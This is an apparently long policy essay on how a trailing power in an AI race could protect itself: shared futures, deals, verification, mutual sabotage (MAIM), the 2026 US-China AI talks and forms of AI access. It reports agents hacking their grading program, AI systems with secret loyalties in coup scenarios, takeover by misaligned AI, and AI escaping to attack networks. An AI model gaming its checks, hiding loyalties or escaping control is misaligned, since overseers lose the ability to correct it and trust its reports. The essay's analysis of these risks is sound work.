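Rivals who share the future can still fight. The table shows how likely a war that ruins everything for both would have to be before sharing is no better than gambling on sole control. The table assumes that the contest for sole control is itself safe.

| The actor's aims | Value of sharing if there is no war | Chance of war that cancels the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, no trade | 0.5 | 0% |
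| Diminishing returns (square root) | 0.71 | 29% |
| Linear, with a trade worth 0.8 | 0.8 | 38% |
| Content with 1% of resources | 1 | 50% |

The contest would probably be dangerous too. If it had a 25% chance of ending in disaster, even a linear actor with nothing to trade could accept the same chance of war later.

Threats could do as much damage as war. Suppose one power cares deeply about animals and the other doesn't. The second can commit to mistreating billions of animals unless the first hands over resources. Whether or not the first power gives in, it would have been better off if the second had never existed. Powers with scruples are at a particular disadvantage, because they can lose resources to extortion but won't extort anything in return.

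Carrying out even a few threats could do enough harm to outweigh the gains from trade. Suppose a shared future is worth 0.8 before threats, and 1% of all resources go into carrying them out. If those resources do ten times as much harm as they could have done good, the future is worth about 0.7. If they do a hundred times as much harm, it is worth about −0.2.

Having one winner has a real advantage, because a sole ruler has no equal who could extort it. Moorhouse and MacAskill say that they haven't studied threats closely, and that others publish little about them for fear of making them more likely. They also doubt that every side would accept a legal system that reliably prevented threats, or that such a system would last. Threats are probably the biggest gap in the case for sharing.

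### Whether the winner would come to want the right things

Who won would matter less if any ruler, given time and good advice, ended up with the right values. A surprising number of readers of drafts of *Convergence and Compromise* believed something like this, and thought that even a world dictatorship could turn out very well.

Moorhouse and MacAskill think it's unlikely. They assume that only a narrow range of futures achieves most of the possible value, so a ruler with nearly the right values could still lose most of it. Someone who thinks a free, peaceful and comfortable world would be close to the best possible has less reason to worry about this.

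People with different values agree today that health and wealth are good, largely because both are useful for almost any purpose. With better technology they could pursue their final aims directly, and the agreement might end. A life designed for maximum pleasure could become featureless bliss, with no room for the preferences someone else wanted to satisfy. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare people to walkers who set out from the same spot. After 10 metres they are close together whatever direction each took, but after 100 miles a small difference in direction has put them far apart.

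Past moral progress is only modest evidence that more will follow. Much of it happened because people who suffered an injustice protested, went on strike or formed movements. Chickens can't do that, and developers could train digital minds never to complain.

Superintelligent advisers could correct a ruler's factual mistakes and bad logic, but only if the ruler wants the advice. Politicians today mostly choose advisers who share their outlook. Extreme wealth may not make people generous. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return. They give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that return.

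A more philosophical argument concerns what the right values are. If moral truths exist independently of what anyone thinks, they may be so strange that people avoid learning them, or ignore them once they have. If there are no such truths, there is no obvious reason for people with different starting points to reach exactly the same conclusions. For example, two people who both want to maximise pleasure might still disagree about which experiences are best and what kind of mind should have them.

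Moorhouse and MacAskill therefore put most of their hope in a minority that finds the right values and trades with everyone else. The minority could be small, perhaps one person in a million, as long as it has some resources to bargain with. MacAskill once thought that the future, if humanity survives, would on average achieve less than 1% of its potential value. According to Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, this argument is part of why he raised his estimate to 5 to 10%, leaving aside the risk of suffering on an enormous scale.

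This hope depends on how many people have power. Suppose one person in 1,000 would find the right values, and rulers are a random sample of humanity. A ruling group of ten has about a 1% chance of including such a person, and a group of 1,000 has about a 63% chance. If two governments, each run by ten people, divide the world between them, the chance that at least one of them includes such a person is only about 2%. A balance between Washington and Beijing would therefore add little moral variety unless many people in each country had a real say.

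Anyone unsure which moral view is right faces a version of the original gamble. Suppose there are ten views, each equally likely to be correct. A single winner who holds one of them has a 10% chance of using all the resources well, while an equal division guarantees that a tenth of the resources goes to the correct view. The two are equally good in expectation if value on the correct view rises in proportion to resources. Sharing is far better if a tenth is enough to achieve most of what matters on that view. Moral uncertainty is therefore a reason for any winner to set aside some resources for views that take few resources to satisfy.

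### Competition as a distraction

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about philosophy and AI, doubts that dividing power would help people find better values. Dai accepts that competition between independent powers seems to have helped moral progress in the past. But AI designed to persuade could replace the debates behind that progress, and rivals in a hurry might adopt whatever ideas helped them compete. A sole ruler who worried about being wrong could set up better ways to reflect and take as long as needed.

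Dai also expects AI to be worse at philosophy than at mathematics or programming, because developers train it with large amounts of data or quick feedback, and philosophy offers little of either. AI may therefore get better at making bad moral arguments convincing before it gets better at finding good ones. Dai thinks many people would be easy to convince, because they lack both the ability and the training to reflect well on their values, and often take moral positions to gain status.

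Much of this also counts against a sole ruler. A dictator whose AI gave persuasive bad advice would have no rival to point out the mistake, and people who seize the world are unlikely to be those who most doubt their own opinions. Dai's objection is stronger against a shared future in which everyone is rushing. Dai would prefer to pause AI development until people know how to build systems that reason well about philosophy and strategy, and two powers could do that by agreement as well as one could alone.

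### Lock-in, by a ruler or by a treaty

A *lock-in* is a state of affairs that is very hard to change for a very long time. MacAskill expects AI to make lock-in easier, because it could enforce a law or contract indefinitely. A sole ruler could use AI to make a moral mistake permanent. Two powers could do much the same by treaty, for example by dividing up space forever according to the ideas of whoever governed them in 2030. Majorities can also prevent valuable futures by banning things they don't care about.

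MacAskill therefore proposes that major new laws and institutions should expire unless people renew them. Thomas Jefferson similarly argued that every constitution naturally expires after 19 years. A more recent precedent is Intelsat, an international project that built the first global satellite communications network. It began under interim agreements, and members started to negotiate permanent ones five years later. Other countries found it easier to join an American-led project because its first terms were temporary.

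Expiry dates are a bigger problem for a runner-up in AI. A treaty that guarantees its independence for 20 years has lasting value only if the runner-up can still defend itself or bargain when the treaty expires. It might reasonably want a permanent guarantee of its survival and temporary rules for almost everything else.

### Freedom under a kind master

Many people would object to a single ruler even if the results were excellent, because they would be living at somebody else's mercy. The philosopher Philip Pettit develops this objection from the political thought of the Roman republic. In his account, one agent *dominates* another if it has the power to interfere in the other's choices at will, whether or not it ever does.

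The liberal philosopher Isaiah Berlin described a choice as free when all its doors are open. In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* (2024), Pettit adds a doorkeeper who can shut any of them. A person may walk through every door and still depend on the doorkeeper's goodwill. On this view, a runner-up that uses the leader's AI on generous but revocable terms is unfree, even if it prospers.

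Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applies the idea to a superintelligence that cares about people. If nobody could stop it from harming people, they would be like the pets of a kind owner. Even if the AI had no wish to harm them, they would not be free, because freedom requires that it be unable to harm them at will.

Non-domination doesn't require equal power. In *Domination and Subordination* (2026), Pettit asks for enough security that people can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. A rich citizen and a poor one can do this if the law protects both. By analogy, a country whose AI came second could remain free if it had a reliable defence. The philosopher Niko Kolodny, whom Pettit is answering, objects to inferiority more broadly, including having less power or status than others. But Kolodny thinks that only individual people can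 be inferior to one another in this sense, so a country's second place wouldn't in itself make its citizens inferior to anyone.

Pettit also assumes that if the domination of a group matters, it matters because of what it does to the group's members. This limits how far the argument supports the independence of states. Keeping China independent of the United States would protect Chinese officials from American domination, but it would do nothing to protect people in Xinjiang from the unchecked power of those officials.

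Boccacci (2023), in *Domination and Freedom*, argues that a kind master reduces the value of a person's freedom rather than its amount. This view makes it easier to treat domination as a harm that a large enough gain in safety could outweigh.

The political scientist Daniel Deudney extends republican thinking to world order in *Bounding Power*, which Inoguchi (2008) praised for helping to revive classical political theory. Deudney argues that free people have to avoid both *anarchy*, in which nothing restrains violence between states, and *hierarchy*, in which one authority has unchecked power. As weapons become more destructive, the institutions that restrain violence have to cover a larger area, and eventually the whole world. He wants states to bind one another through shared institutions, so an armed standoff between two AI powers wouldn't satisfy him, although it would satisfy someone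 who only wanted to avoid a world ruler.

### Atrocities behind a secure border

Meaningful access to advanced AI protects a cruel government as well as a decent one. Vietnam's invasion of Cambodia ended Khmer Rouge rule in 1979, after the regime had killed well over a million people. If the regime could have deterred the invasion, the killing might have continued. In a world of several secure powers, each could treat its own people, or its digital minds, as badly as it liked.

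Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, uses this kind of case against Sparrow. Luck thinks somebody should dominate a rogue nation if that is the only way to stop it from committing an atrocity. Luck also imagines a corrupt future humanity that plans to strike first at any alien civilisation that has superintelligent AI or will soon build it, and argues that it would be better if an AI were able to stop the attack. In Luck's view, people should want as much freedom as possible, but not so much that nobody could intervene when it was right to do so.

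Koutsakis and Giannakaki (2024), in *There is no "AI" in "Freedom" or in "God"*, call this approach highly problematic if people understand how the AI works, and even more so if they don't. Luck isn't confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of master. The same doubt applies to human rulers, since every great power can claim to be the one that would intervene only for good reasons.

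Suppose any ruler has a 20% chance of becoming atrocious. With one ruler, the whole world has a 20% chance of suffering. With two independent rulers who each hold half the world, the chance that at least one half suffers is 36%, and the chance that both do is 4%. On average, a fifth of the world suffers in either case. Someone who most wants to avoid an atrocity anywhere should prefer one ruler, while someone who most wants a decent society to survive somewhere should prefer two, since that raises the chance from 80% to 96%. The case for two rulers is stronger if a ruler without rivals is more likely to become cruel, which seems plausible because nobody outside could shelter the victims or expose the crimes.

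Trade could help in cases where force can't. If advanced AI makes everyone rich, even a small minority that cares about digital minds might be able to pay others to treat those minds well. But paying a government to stop being cruel makes cruelty profitable, so a deal that ends one atrocity may encourage someone to threaten another.

### Three kinds of monopoly

A single winner could be a misaligned AI, a small group of people, or an authority that answers to those it governs. These differ so much that comparing a shared future with "monopoly" in general makes little sense.

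The outcome under a misaligned AI depends on what it wants. MacAskill thinks an AI that cared somewhat about people might leave them a flourishing society on Earth and take the resources outside the solar system. It might also turn those resources into something worthless, or simulate the torture of its enemies. Giving AI better values is therefore useful even if people lose control of it.

Even if a country wins the race, a group as small as a dozen people could seize power over its citizens from within. According to MacAskill, *AI-Enabled Coups*, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, identifies three dangers. Officials or executives could make AI systems loyal to them personally instead of to an institution. They could give widely used systems secret, undetectable loyalties. Or they could keep the AI that is best at strategy, hacking or weapons design for themselves. Possible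 defences include training AI to obey the law and refuse to help with a coup, buying military AI from several companies, and limiting what even senior executives can do with a system. A runner-up therefore has good reason to care how the leader governs its AI.

In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), Davidson compares the first two monopolies and leans towards the view in the title. People who seize power are often ruthless, and some are vengeful or sadistic. Davidson thinks these traits are less likely in an AI. Developers also reward AI for being kind and honest more consistently than evolution or society rewards people. If an AI did take over, its training to accept human control must have failed, but its training in good values might have partly worked.

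There are good reasons for doubt, and Davidson gives several of them. People know roughly how much human values vary, but much less about what a future AI would want. A dictator who no longer feared anyone would have fewer reasons to be cruel. Developers also increasingly train AI on automated tasks, which reward it for getting things done and not for kindness. One might expect such training to produce agents like the OpenAI ones that tried to hack the program grading them in July 2026. A commenter on a forum copy of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* recalled that several people had considered the question and concluded that human takeover was probably better on average.

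An accountable authority could be a coalition of democracies, a project that all countries share, or one country that divides power among several companies and institutions. It could prevent wars and atrocities as a dictator could, but the people it governed could still correct it. They would need more than a written right to do so. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) points out that independent central banks are acceptable partly because legislators can understand what they do and occasionally change their mandate. If a superintelligence did the authority's work, officials might be able to override it but unable to tell when they should.

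To keep the authority in check, its subjects would probably need capable AI of their own that it couldn't switch off. An accountable monopoly would then contain several independent holders of advanced AI, and would look much more like Deudney's system of mutual restraint than one side's victory.

People who agree on all these facts could still rank the outcomes differently:

| Ranking | Value judgement behind it |
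|---|---|
| Shared future above misaligned AI | People should decide what the future is for, even if they often decide badly |
| Misaligned AI above a small group | Deliberate cruelty is much worse than a wasted universe |
| Small group above misaligned AI | It matters a great deal that recognisably human lives continue |
| Accountable authority above shared future | Stopping atrocities everywhere is worth giving up independence |
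| Shared future above accountable authority | Peoples should be able to live by rules that most of the world rejects |

### When defeat looks worse than disaster

Some people would rather see both sides destroyed than let their rival win. In terms of welfare, this makes sense only if the rival's future would contain more bad than good. Most dictatorships don't meet that standard. Life in them can be frightening and unjust, but most people there still want to live and have children. A future in which the rival tortured people for revenge, or created vast numbers of suffering digital minds, might meet it. People who consider life without freedom worse than death would say that many more futures do.

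Even then, a shared future may still be better than extinction. Suppose an actor with linear aims rates its own victory at 1, human extinction at 0 and its rival's victory at −0.2. Dividing the future equally is worth 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4, so the actor should much prefer sharing to extinction. An equal split is worse than extinction only if the rival's victory is worth less than −1, that is, if the rival would do more harm with a given share of resources than the actor would do good.

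The threshold also depends on the kind of disaster. This actor might value a future in which an AI took over but left people a good life on Earth at 0.1. If it rated its rival's victory at 0.05, it would rather lose control of its own AI than lose the race. Davidson's ranking could therefore be a dangerous influence on someone who regarded the rival government as a small group of tyrants. Enmity in Armstrong's model goes no higher than 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. If enmity were higher, a runner-up that couldn't win might sabotage the leader's precautions.

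A mistake about the rival would be very serious, because extinction is permanent, while most bad governments eventually fall or change. The Soviet Union collapsed after 69 years, and China changed enormously in the decades after Mao's death. If the rival could lock in its victory forever, such change would no longer be possible, so a government that fears its rival's values has a strong reason to make sure that nobody's victory can be permanent.

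## Agreements that could protect the runner-up

A government can insure itself against losing only while it might still win. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), by Fin Moorhouse, compares this to insuring a house against lightning. The owner and the insurer can both gain from a policy agreed before a strike, but afterwards the insurer has no reason to sell one. Similarly, the United States and China could both gain from promising to share the future while either might win, but a country that had clearly won would have no selfish reason to make that promise.

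### A deal before anyone has won

In Moorhouse's main example, two countries each control 10 units of resources today. Without a deal, one gains a decisive strategic advantage and ends up with 10,000 units, while the other falls to 1. Each has an even chance of winning. Both value every tenfold gain equally, so going from 10 units to 100 is worth as much to them as going from 100 to 1,000.

The value of *r* units is then log₁₀(*r*), so 10,000 units are worth 4 and one unit is worth 0. A 50% chance of each is worth 2, the same as a guaranteed 100 units. A deal could guarantee each country 5,000 units, fifty times as much.

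How much the loser ends up with matters less than one might expect. If the loser kept all 10 of its present units, the contest would be worth the same to each side as a guaranteed 316 units. If the loser somehow ended up with 100, the figure would be 1,000, still far below 5,000.

Uneven odds matter more. If the leader wins with probability *p*, it should accept any guaranteed amount above 10^(4*p*) units, and the runner-up should accept anything above 10^(4(1 − *p*)). They can bargain over the rest of the 10,000:

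| Leader's chance of winning | Least the leader should accept | Least the runner-up should accept | Left to bargain over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,689 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

An even split is acceptable to both sides as long as each side's chance of winning is between about 8% and 92%. Outside that range a deal is still possible, but the runner-up has to settle for less than half. If the leader's chance is 99%, the runner-up can get at most about 9% of the total.

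The two governments can reach a deal without agreeing on the odds. If each were 90% sure of winning, each would demand 3,981 units, and the total of 7,962 would still leave room for a deal. If each were 95% sure, their demands would add up to 12,619, more than there is to share. The proposal can therefore work even if both governments are quite overconfident, but not if they are as certain of victory as some officials say they are in public.

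Two governments that value every unit equally have no reason to make such an agreement, since neither gains by swapping an even chance of everything for a guaranteed half. If only one government values units this way, it can still do well by demanding, say, 7,000 units from a cautious rival that would accept anything above 100. A government can therefore get better terms by convincing its rival that it doesn't mind gambling, and one way to do that is to act recklessly in the race.

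The example also assumes that somebody will win everything if there is no deal. If Fearon is right that nuclear weapons would protect China anyway, the loser keeps much more than 1 unit, and both the need for a deal and the gain from it are smaller.

### Who gains by waiting

The gain from a deal tends to shrink with time. If both governments expected the American chance of winning to rise next year, they would already have raised their estimates, so news can move the odds either way. But a move towards certainty reduces the gain by more than an equal move towards even odds increases it.

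If the United States has an 80% chance of winning, the contest is worth as much to it as a guaranteed 1,585 units, and as much to China as about 6. That leaves 8,409 units to bargain over. If they split that equally, the United States gets 5,789 units in all and China gets 4,211.

Now suppose that next year's news will move the American chance to 70% or 90%, with equal probability. If the two governments wait and then divide the gain equally, the United States will get either 5,308 or 6,989 units, and China either 4,692 or 3,011. The United States values that prospect as much as a guaranteed 6,091 units, so it would rather wait, while China values it as much as a guaranteed 3,759. But China can offer the United States more to settle today. A deal that gives the United States 6,150 units and China 3,850 is better for both than waiting.

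A runner-up should therefore be willing to make concessions for an early agreement, but it could concede too much. When Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares of the national wealth in the 1990s, most people sold them almost at once for very little, and a few insiders became extremely rich. A poor country might sell its claim to resources in space just as cheaply. Moorhouse suggests limiting how much of the future anyone may sign away early, perhaps to 10% of an individual's eventual claim, and cancelling deals that were clearly foolish given what was known at the time.

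### Why the winner would keep its word

In 1994 Ukraine agreed to give up the nuclear weapons it had inherited from the Soviet Union, and in return Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect its borders. Russia seized Crimea twenty years later and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022. Ukraine could appeal to the promise but had no nuclear weapons left to deter the attack.

The winner of an AI race could break its word even more safely, since it would no longer need other states' goodwill.

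The numbers in Moorhouse's example can be used to estimate how much trust a deal would need. Suppose a country that signs has to stop competing and loses everything if the other side cheats. A half share is worth about 3.7 on the logarithmic scale. With even odds, the contest is worth 2, so signing makes sense only if the rival is at least 54% likely to keep its word. If the leader has an 80% chance of winning, it needs to be 87% confident that the runner-up will comply, while the runner-up needs to be only 22% confident that the leader will. A weak runner-up can reasonably accept a fairly unreliable promise because its alternative is so poor, and it may be harder to reassure the leader that the runner-up isn't cheating.

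### Growing in step

The two sides could try to keep either from becoming strong enough to break the deal. They would agree to keep the balance between them roughly constant as both grew, and each would respond to small violations with small penalties. According to Moorhouse, this can work only if each side can see what the other is building, no single violation is decisive, and both care enough about future cooperation to give up a quick gain.

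American and Soviet arms treaties met these conditions fairly well. Satellites and inspectors could count missile silos, which took a long time to build, so a country that cheated would probably have been caught before it gained much. An AI programme could move much faster. Inspectors would have to visit often enough to catch a secret project before its capability had doubled more than once or twice, and be able to recognise a better algorithm.

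Rivals can also keep the balance by staying vulnerable to each other. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union limited their own missile defences so that each could still be sure of hitting the other. Two AI powers could similarly each leave the other some means of disabling their AI systems. A country would then need a much larger lead to gain from cheating.

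### Terms that can change

An agreement could be temporary, like the first terms of Intelsat, or open to review. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 allowed for a review after thirty years, which helped countries sign without knowing what Antarctica's resources were worth.

But an expiry date leaves a weakened runner-up exposed once the agreement ends. It may also undermine the agreement years earlier, because both sides may start racing for a better bargaining position.

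Contract law offers some ways to make a long agreement flexible without reopening all of it. The parties can write a general standard, such as a duty to leave the other side secure, and appoint an arbitrator to decide later what it requires. Or one party can make an offer that it can't withdraw and that the other can accept at a future date. With both methods, the parties set limits now but leave a decision to people who will know more.

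Owen Cotton-Barratt raised a more radical version in a comment on finm's post. He asked why the parties should specify what they are exchanging at all, when they could state general principles and trust wiser people to interpret them fairly. That would avoid some foolish commitments. But a runner-up should worry about who those people will be, since the winner may appoint them or build the AI that advises them.

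Treaty law can also release a state from its obligations when circumstances change dramatically. An intelligence explosion would be an extreme change, and the winner could cite it as a reason to withdraw. The treaty would therefore have to say explicitly that it exists to govern an intelligence explosion.

### AI that obeys the agreement

Even a sincere promise gives little protection if the AI systems that act for a country or company ignore it. Suppose two companies agree to split the profits from advanced AI, so that neither has to rush. One of them then builds an agent whose only goal is to raise the company's share price. The agent could create a second agent that earns money on its own and sends it straight to the shareholders. None of the money would pass through the company, so the partner would have nothing to claim. The first agent might also corrupt the legal process if the partner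 sued, so a partner that expected all this would not sign the agreement.

*Law-following AI* proposes a way to reduce the problem. Both companies would train their capable agents to obey the law and treat the agreement as binding, and a neutral inspector sworn to secrecy would check this. Neither company could use AI against the other in court unless both had the same AI. If a clause was ambiguous, the agents would follow the stricter reading.

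This works best for companies, which are subject to courts. A government can change its own laws, so AI that merely obeyed American law would give China little protection. The systems would have to follow the treaty even when their own government ordered them to break it. Moorhouse considers AI systems that would retaliate in proportion to any violation, and others that could damage their own country's facilities if that country broke the deal.

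A machine of this kind could make a promise believable because the people who made the promise could no longer take it back. But each country would have to prove to the other that its system worked as described and that it hadn't secretly built another one without the restrictions. A false alarm could also start a conflict that nobody wanted. Many governments would object to the idea itself, since they want AI that follows their orders, and this AI would be useful only if it sometimes refused.

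### An enforcer that belongs to neither side

The two powers could instead build the enforcer together. In Moorhouse's version, the United States and China create an impartial military, strong enough to deter either of them and controlled by AI systems that uphold the agreement. Countries have never managed this with human soldiers, because political actors would have a strong incentive to seize any force able to restrain great powers. Moorhouse thinks AI might help, since both sides could design the systems together, check their goals and make them hard to tamper with.

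However, an enforcer that could prevent any challenge to the agreement would be close to a singleton, with the usual drawback that nobody could correct it. Such an enforcer might be better for a runner-up than depending on the winner, but only if the runner-up trusted the enforcing system's alignment more than it trusted the winner.

A gradual merger is less frightening. European countries handed trade policy, competition rules and, in many cases, their currencies to common institutions, partly to make war between them unthinkable. The United States and China could begin by sharing a few functions, the most ambitious of which would be a joint AI laboratory. But the European countries took decades to do this, and most of them were already allies.

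Moorhouse is unsure whether any of these methods would work, but is more hopeful than not, especially if governments combine several. If neither side weakens itself by signing an agreement, even a small chance that both will honour it is a gain.

### Threatening to sabotage the leader

A runner-up that does not trust any promise can try to make sure that nobody wins. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls its version of this idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, if one state tries to dominate the others through AI, its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds. They have reason to do so whether they expect the project to succeed or to get out of control, since either outcome would threaten their survival.

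The sabotage could escalate in steps:

1. spying on the developers
2. secretly tampering with training runs, or making chips fail more often
3. openly attacking data centres or their power plants with cyberweapons
4. striking them with missiles
5. threatening targets that have nothing to do with AI

Hendrycks and colleagues think this standoff is already nearly the default. Data centres above ground can't withstand hypersonic missiles. Building them underground could take three to five times as long and cost several hundred billion dollars, and spies and hackers could still get in. They compare covert sabotage to Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's nuclear enrichment programme. They also want rivals to build data centres far from cities and to make the steps clear to one another, so that nobody mistakes a cyberattack on a training run for the start of a war.

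The threat of sabotage appeals to a runner-up because ruining a training run is much easier than winning the race, and the protection doesn't depend on the leader's goodwill. Hendrycks and colleagues also expect the threat to help diplomacy, because a state that risks losing its data centres has reason to admit inspectors and show that it is only running ordinary services. They doubt that a voluntary halt could work without such a threat, because the abilities that would trigger a halt, such as hacking, are the ones that armed forces want.

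In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for RAND, the political scientist Michael Mazarr doubts the threat because, without nuclear weapons, neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory. That is a good objection to missile strikes but a weaker one to covert sabotage, which could aim at a single large training run. The threat of sabotage may still fail just when the runner-up most needs it, because the leader's AI is likely to be better at finding intruders. Mazarr adds that a country that reached superintelligence before its rivals acted could prevent the attack.

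It would also be very difficult to know when to attack. Suppose there is a 2% chance in any year that a rival is close to a decisive breakthrough, and that intelligence agencies raise the alarm 90% of the time when it is and 10% of the time when it isn't. About 84% of their alarms would be false. Mazarr fears a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watches the other with growing paranoia.

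He also thinks the comparison with the Cold War is backwards. Weapons that could survive an attack removed the temptation to strike first, whereas MAIM would keep both sides permanently ready to do so.

The leader can also use the threat against the runner-up. If any state may disable a project it considers too dangerous, the leader may disable one that is about to catch up. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. South Korea and Brazil would gain little from the arrangement, since they probably couldn't sabotage a superpower's AI and would have no say in when others did.

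### Restraint and resilience

Mazarr wants the United States and China to do the opposite and formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. His strategy, *Resilient Equilibrium*, also calls for better intelligence about rival programmes, enough investment to avoid falling decisively behind, and above all preparation for attacks and accidents. Countries would spread out and protect their data centres, secure their power grids and practise working with damaged systems, so that an attacker could never be sure of escaping retaliation.

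The strategy depends on Mazarr's forecast that superintelligence will arrive in many small steps and at different times in different fields. New drugs will still need trials and new weapons factories, so he expects no single moment when one side can impose its will. If he is right, a runner-up has time to adapt and little reason to attack. But if an intelligence explosion happens within a few months, a runner-up that has promised not to interfere may have given up its last chance to stop the leader.

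The runner-up would also give up more than the leader by making the promise. Sabotage is one of the few ways for a country that is behind to stop one that is ahead, while the leader has less need to sabotage its rival. China might reasonably ask for something in return, such as a limit on how far the American lead may grow.

The two strategies are hard to combine because MAIM needs data centres that rivals can find and damage, while Mazarr wants to hide and harden them. Hidden data centres would also make it harder to verify a halt or a promise to grow in step. Preparing power grids, hospitals and food supplies for disruption doesn't have this drawback, and a runner-up could start on it without anyone's agreement.

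### Promising to yield

A runner-up could also reduce the danger by promising to stop competing. OpenAI made an unusual commitment of this kind in its 2018 charter. It would "stop competing with and start assisting" another project that shared its values and took safety seriously if that project came close to building human-level AI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the other project succeeding within two years.

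In Armstrong's race model, a runner-up that really felt this way would have no enmity, and the leader could take every precaution. But under the promise, OpenAI alone would decide whether a rival's values were good enough and whether it was close enough to building AGI, and it would have strong commercial reasons to say no. It could also rewrite its charter. In September 2026, when Anthropic was ahead, the two companies were still competing.

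The clause also gave nothing in return to the company that stepped aside. That company might ask the winner for a board seat or a say in how it used the technology. Without such terms, its managers would be asking investors and staff to rely on a competitor's kindness.

No great power is likely to promise to yield, but governments could use a similar period of warning to negotiate. Suppose a government has strong evidence that its rival will be able to deploy advanced AI within two years. It might accept this, as Britain accepted American leadership in the mid-twentieth century. It might try to stop the rival with sanctions or sabotage and risk a war. Or the two might agree before deployment on what the system will be used for.

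The agreement would at least have to require the leader to show that its AI was aligned before using it, and to use it only for purposes that both governments had accepted. The governments could probably agree quickly to allow medical research and clean energy, and to ban using the AI to impose one government's ideology. Agreeing on physics would be harder, because the same research might lead to a new source of energy or a new weapon.

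The runner-up would also want to verify that the leader was complying. It could inspect the training data for signs that the system was being prepared for war, and ask for notice of large training runs. The two governments might even fit the largest computers with locks that they could open only together, modelled on the devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. These measures offer the most protection before deployment. Afterwards, a capable enough system might help its owner get round them, so the runner-up would still need one of the methods for keeping a winner to its word.

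### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

The two governments have begun to talk about AI, but not about any of this. They agreed in May to start a dialogue, and Xi Jinping made a state visit to Washington in September. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) and a matching statement from China's State Council both announce a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange in or by November, and a channel for communicating about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both passages on AI.

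The White House said both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers, but the Chinese text still uses "AI". Although this difference is minor, a treaty on sharing the future would need more careful drafting.

The American text on the US-China incident channel doesn't define an incident (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). By mid-November, public statements still didn't say who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (2026). The two governments also planned to exchange methods for testing advanced models (EconoTimes, *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents*, 2026) and agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety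 channel*).

If an AI system escaped from an American company and attacked Chinese networks, Washington could use a working channel to tell Beijing that the attack was an accident. The channel might also keep a government from acting on a false alarm about its rival's progress, if it believed what the rival told it.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed AI should not carry out major military actions without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The official Chinese account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), is vaguer. It reports that Xi called on both countries to keep AI under human control and guard against its security risks, but doesn't mention military decisions. It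 also reports that the two sides will draw up an action plan for "strategic stability". More than a week after the meeting, neither government had explained how the military understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

Keeping people involved makes an accidental war less likely, but it wouldn't stop a leader that chose to use its advantage, because a person could give the order. The published terms don't promise the loser any resources, limit the leader's advantage, let either side inspect the other's laboratories, or rule out sabotage.

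Meanwhile, American policy was widening the gap. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department moved to tighten China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. In September, Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, had rejected any "globalist scheme of control", a position that seems to rule out a jointly built enforcer and probably most kinds of binding inspection.

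Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. A joint promise not to attack each other's AI laboratories would fit into the existing talks and would not require inspectors or a new institution. As the runner-up, China would give up more than the United States by making the promise.

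## What access to AI the runner-up would keep

The terms that the United States and China published in 2026 don't entitle the runner-up to use the leader's AI. A better agreement might, but "access" can mean anything from a yearly payment to a copy of the leader's best model. A country that runs the model on its own computers is much safer than one whose ministries send their questions to a data centre in the leader's country.

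### From a share of the money to a laboratory of one's own

| Form of access | Who can withdraw it | What it is enough for | Main misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of income | Whoever pays, at any time | Prosperity | Rulers keep the money or spend it on weapons |
| Use over the internet | The company or its government, within hours | Prosperity, and some defence while it lasts | Fraud and hacking, though the company can watch for them |
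| Copy of the model | Nobody, but the developer can withhold the next version | Prosperity, and defence until the copy is out of date | Almost anything, because the holder can remove the safeguards |
| Guaranteed computing power | The host country if the chips are abroad; if they are at home, suppliers can only withhold replacements | Little without a good model to run | Running harmful AI on a large scale |
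| Training one's own models | Nobody quickly, though chip suppliers can slow it down | Both, if the models stay close to the frontier | Building a system that nobody can control |

The runner-up may have money for hospitals and pensions, but it can't buy a defence that the leader refuses to sell. If its armed forces use a foreign model online, the company that runs it may be able to read their requests, including any plans for air defences.

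A copy is secure only if its holder can run it without the developer's help. If an American company installs a model in Seoul but encrypts the parameters and keeps the key, the company can still switch the model off.

China already trains its own models, so it would keep advanced AI even if every American company refused to serve it. American chip controls can slow Chinese developers, but they can't make existing models stop working. Most other countries depend on the first four forms of access, and in 2026 they learned how quickly they could lose one.

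### Nineteen days without Fable and Mythos

On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity.

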